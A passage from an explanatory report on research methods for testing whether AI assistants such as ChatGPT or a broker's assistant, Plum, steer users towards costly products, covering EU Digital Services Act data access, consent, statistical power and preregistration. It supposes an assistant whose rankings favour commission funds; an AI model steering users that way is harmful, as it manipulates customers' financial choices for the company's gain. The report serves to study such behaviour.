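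The last route is a legal one. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, lets approved researchers request internal data from very large platforms and search engines to study systemic risks, meaning risks to society as a whole. The European Commission put ChatGPT in the search engine category on 31 August 2026 and gave it until January 2027 to comply (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, above the threshold of 45 million, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*.

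The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) gives researchers generous access on paper. Its examples of what they may request include what individual users saw and did and the results of A/B tests. Companies must also supply documentation such as changelogs, which would help researchers date model changes. Companies can't refuse automatically on commercial grounds, though they may ask for tighter security. But a company can reply that the data don't exist, so researchers could obtain a log of failed searches only if OpenAI keeps one. Researchers also can't require OpenAI to run an experiment.

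It is unclear whether the access extends to ordinary chats. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that most people's use of ChatGPT doesn't involve searching the web, but argue that the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. Steering users towards costly products is also not obviously a systemic risk. The best argument for such a request is probably that the law's list of systemic risks includes harm to fundamental rights, among them a high level of consumer protection. Article 40 would not apply to Plum unless it had 45 million users in the EU.

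Nobody seems to have obtained internal data this way yet. Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), notes on a conference talk given that September, reports that none had yet been approved. Vermeulen and Lemoine write that the non-profit AlgorithmWatch already has access for its work on Google's AI summaries, but AlgorithmWatch itself describes only a request. It wants to know how many people still visit websites after a search that shows a summary, which is close to asking what people do after a chatbot's answer.

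One team applied for TikTok data on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened. On 19 February it learned that it had failed five of the seven criteria, according to the DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026). Two of the team's members had already taken part in a pilot of the process.

### Consent and null results

If Plum told customers in advance that it was testing whether its suggestions steer them, they would look for steering. Plum could instead ask for general consent to research on different versions of the assistant, explain the details afterwards and let people withdraw their data. If Plum asked for consent after the session, customers annoyed by a failed search might refuse more often, and the groups would no longer match. Asking beforehand keeps the comparison fair, although the result then applies only to the kind of customer who agrees. If one in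 five agrees, Plum needs 540,000 sessions to end up with 108,000.

It would be wrong to invent a harmful ranking and test it on people's savings. But if Plum's ranking already favours its commission funds, the experiment can show some customers the neutral list instead, which leaves nobody worse off than before.

Research under Article 40 doesn't require each user's consent. Researchers who request personal data can rely on the public interest or on legitimate interests under EU data protection law, and must show that they have assessed the risks to users' privacy. This would avoid the bias that comes from studying only volunteers, but people who told a chatbot about their debts may never learn that a researcher has read the conversation.

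A study that finds no effect is useful if it was large enough to detect one. With 28,000 sessions and 7% failures, the standard error is 0.7 points, and the study would miss a true effect of 1 point about seven times in ten. Only estimates of about 1.4 points or more would be statistically significant. If companies published only their significant increases, every published figure from studies of that size would overstate a true 1-point effect by at least 38%.

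The usual protection is to register the analysis and the smallest effect of interest before seeing the data, then publish the estimate with its confidence interval whatever the result. Salvi and colleagues registered their predictions and reported that at least three failed, including the prediction that chatting would make people keener to keep their book than searching would. Researchers approved under Article 40 must commit to publishing their results free of charge, according to the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*. A broker studying its own assistant has no such duty. Before a study starts, outside researchers working with a broker should get a written agreement that the company may check the paper for customers' private data but may not stop its publication.
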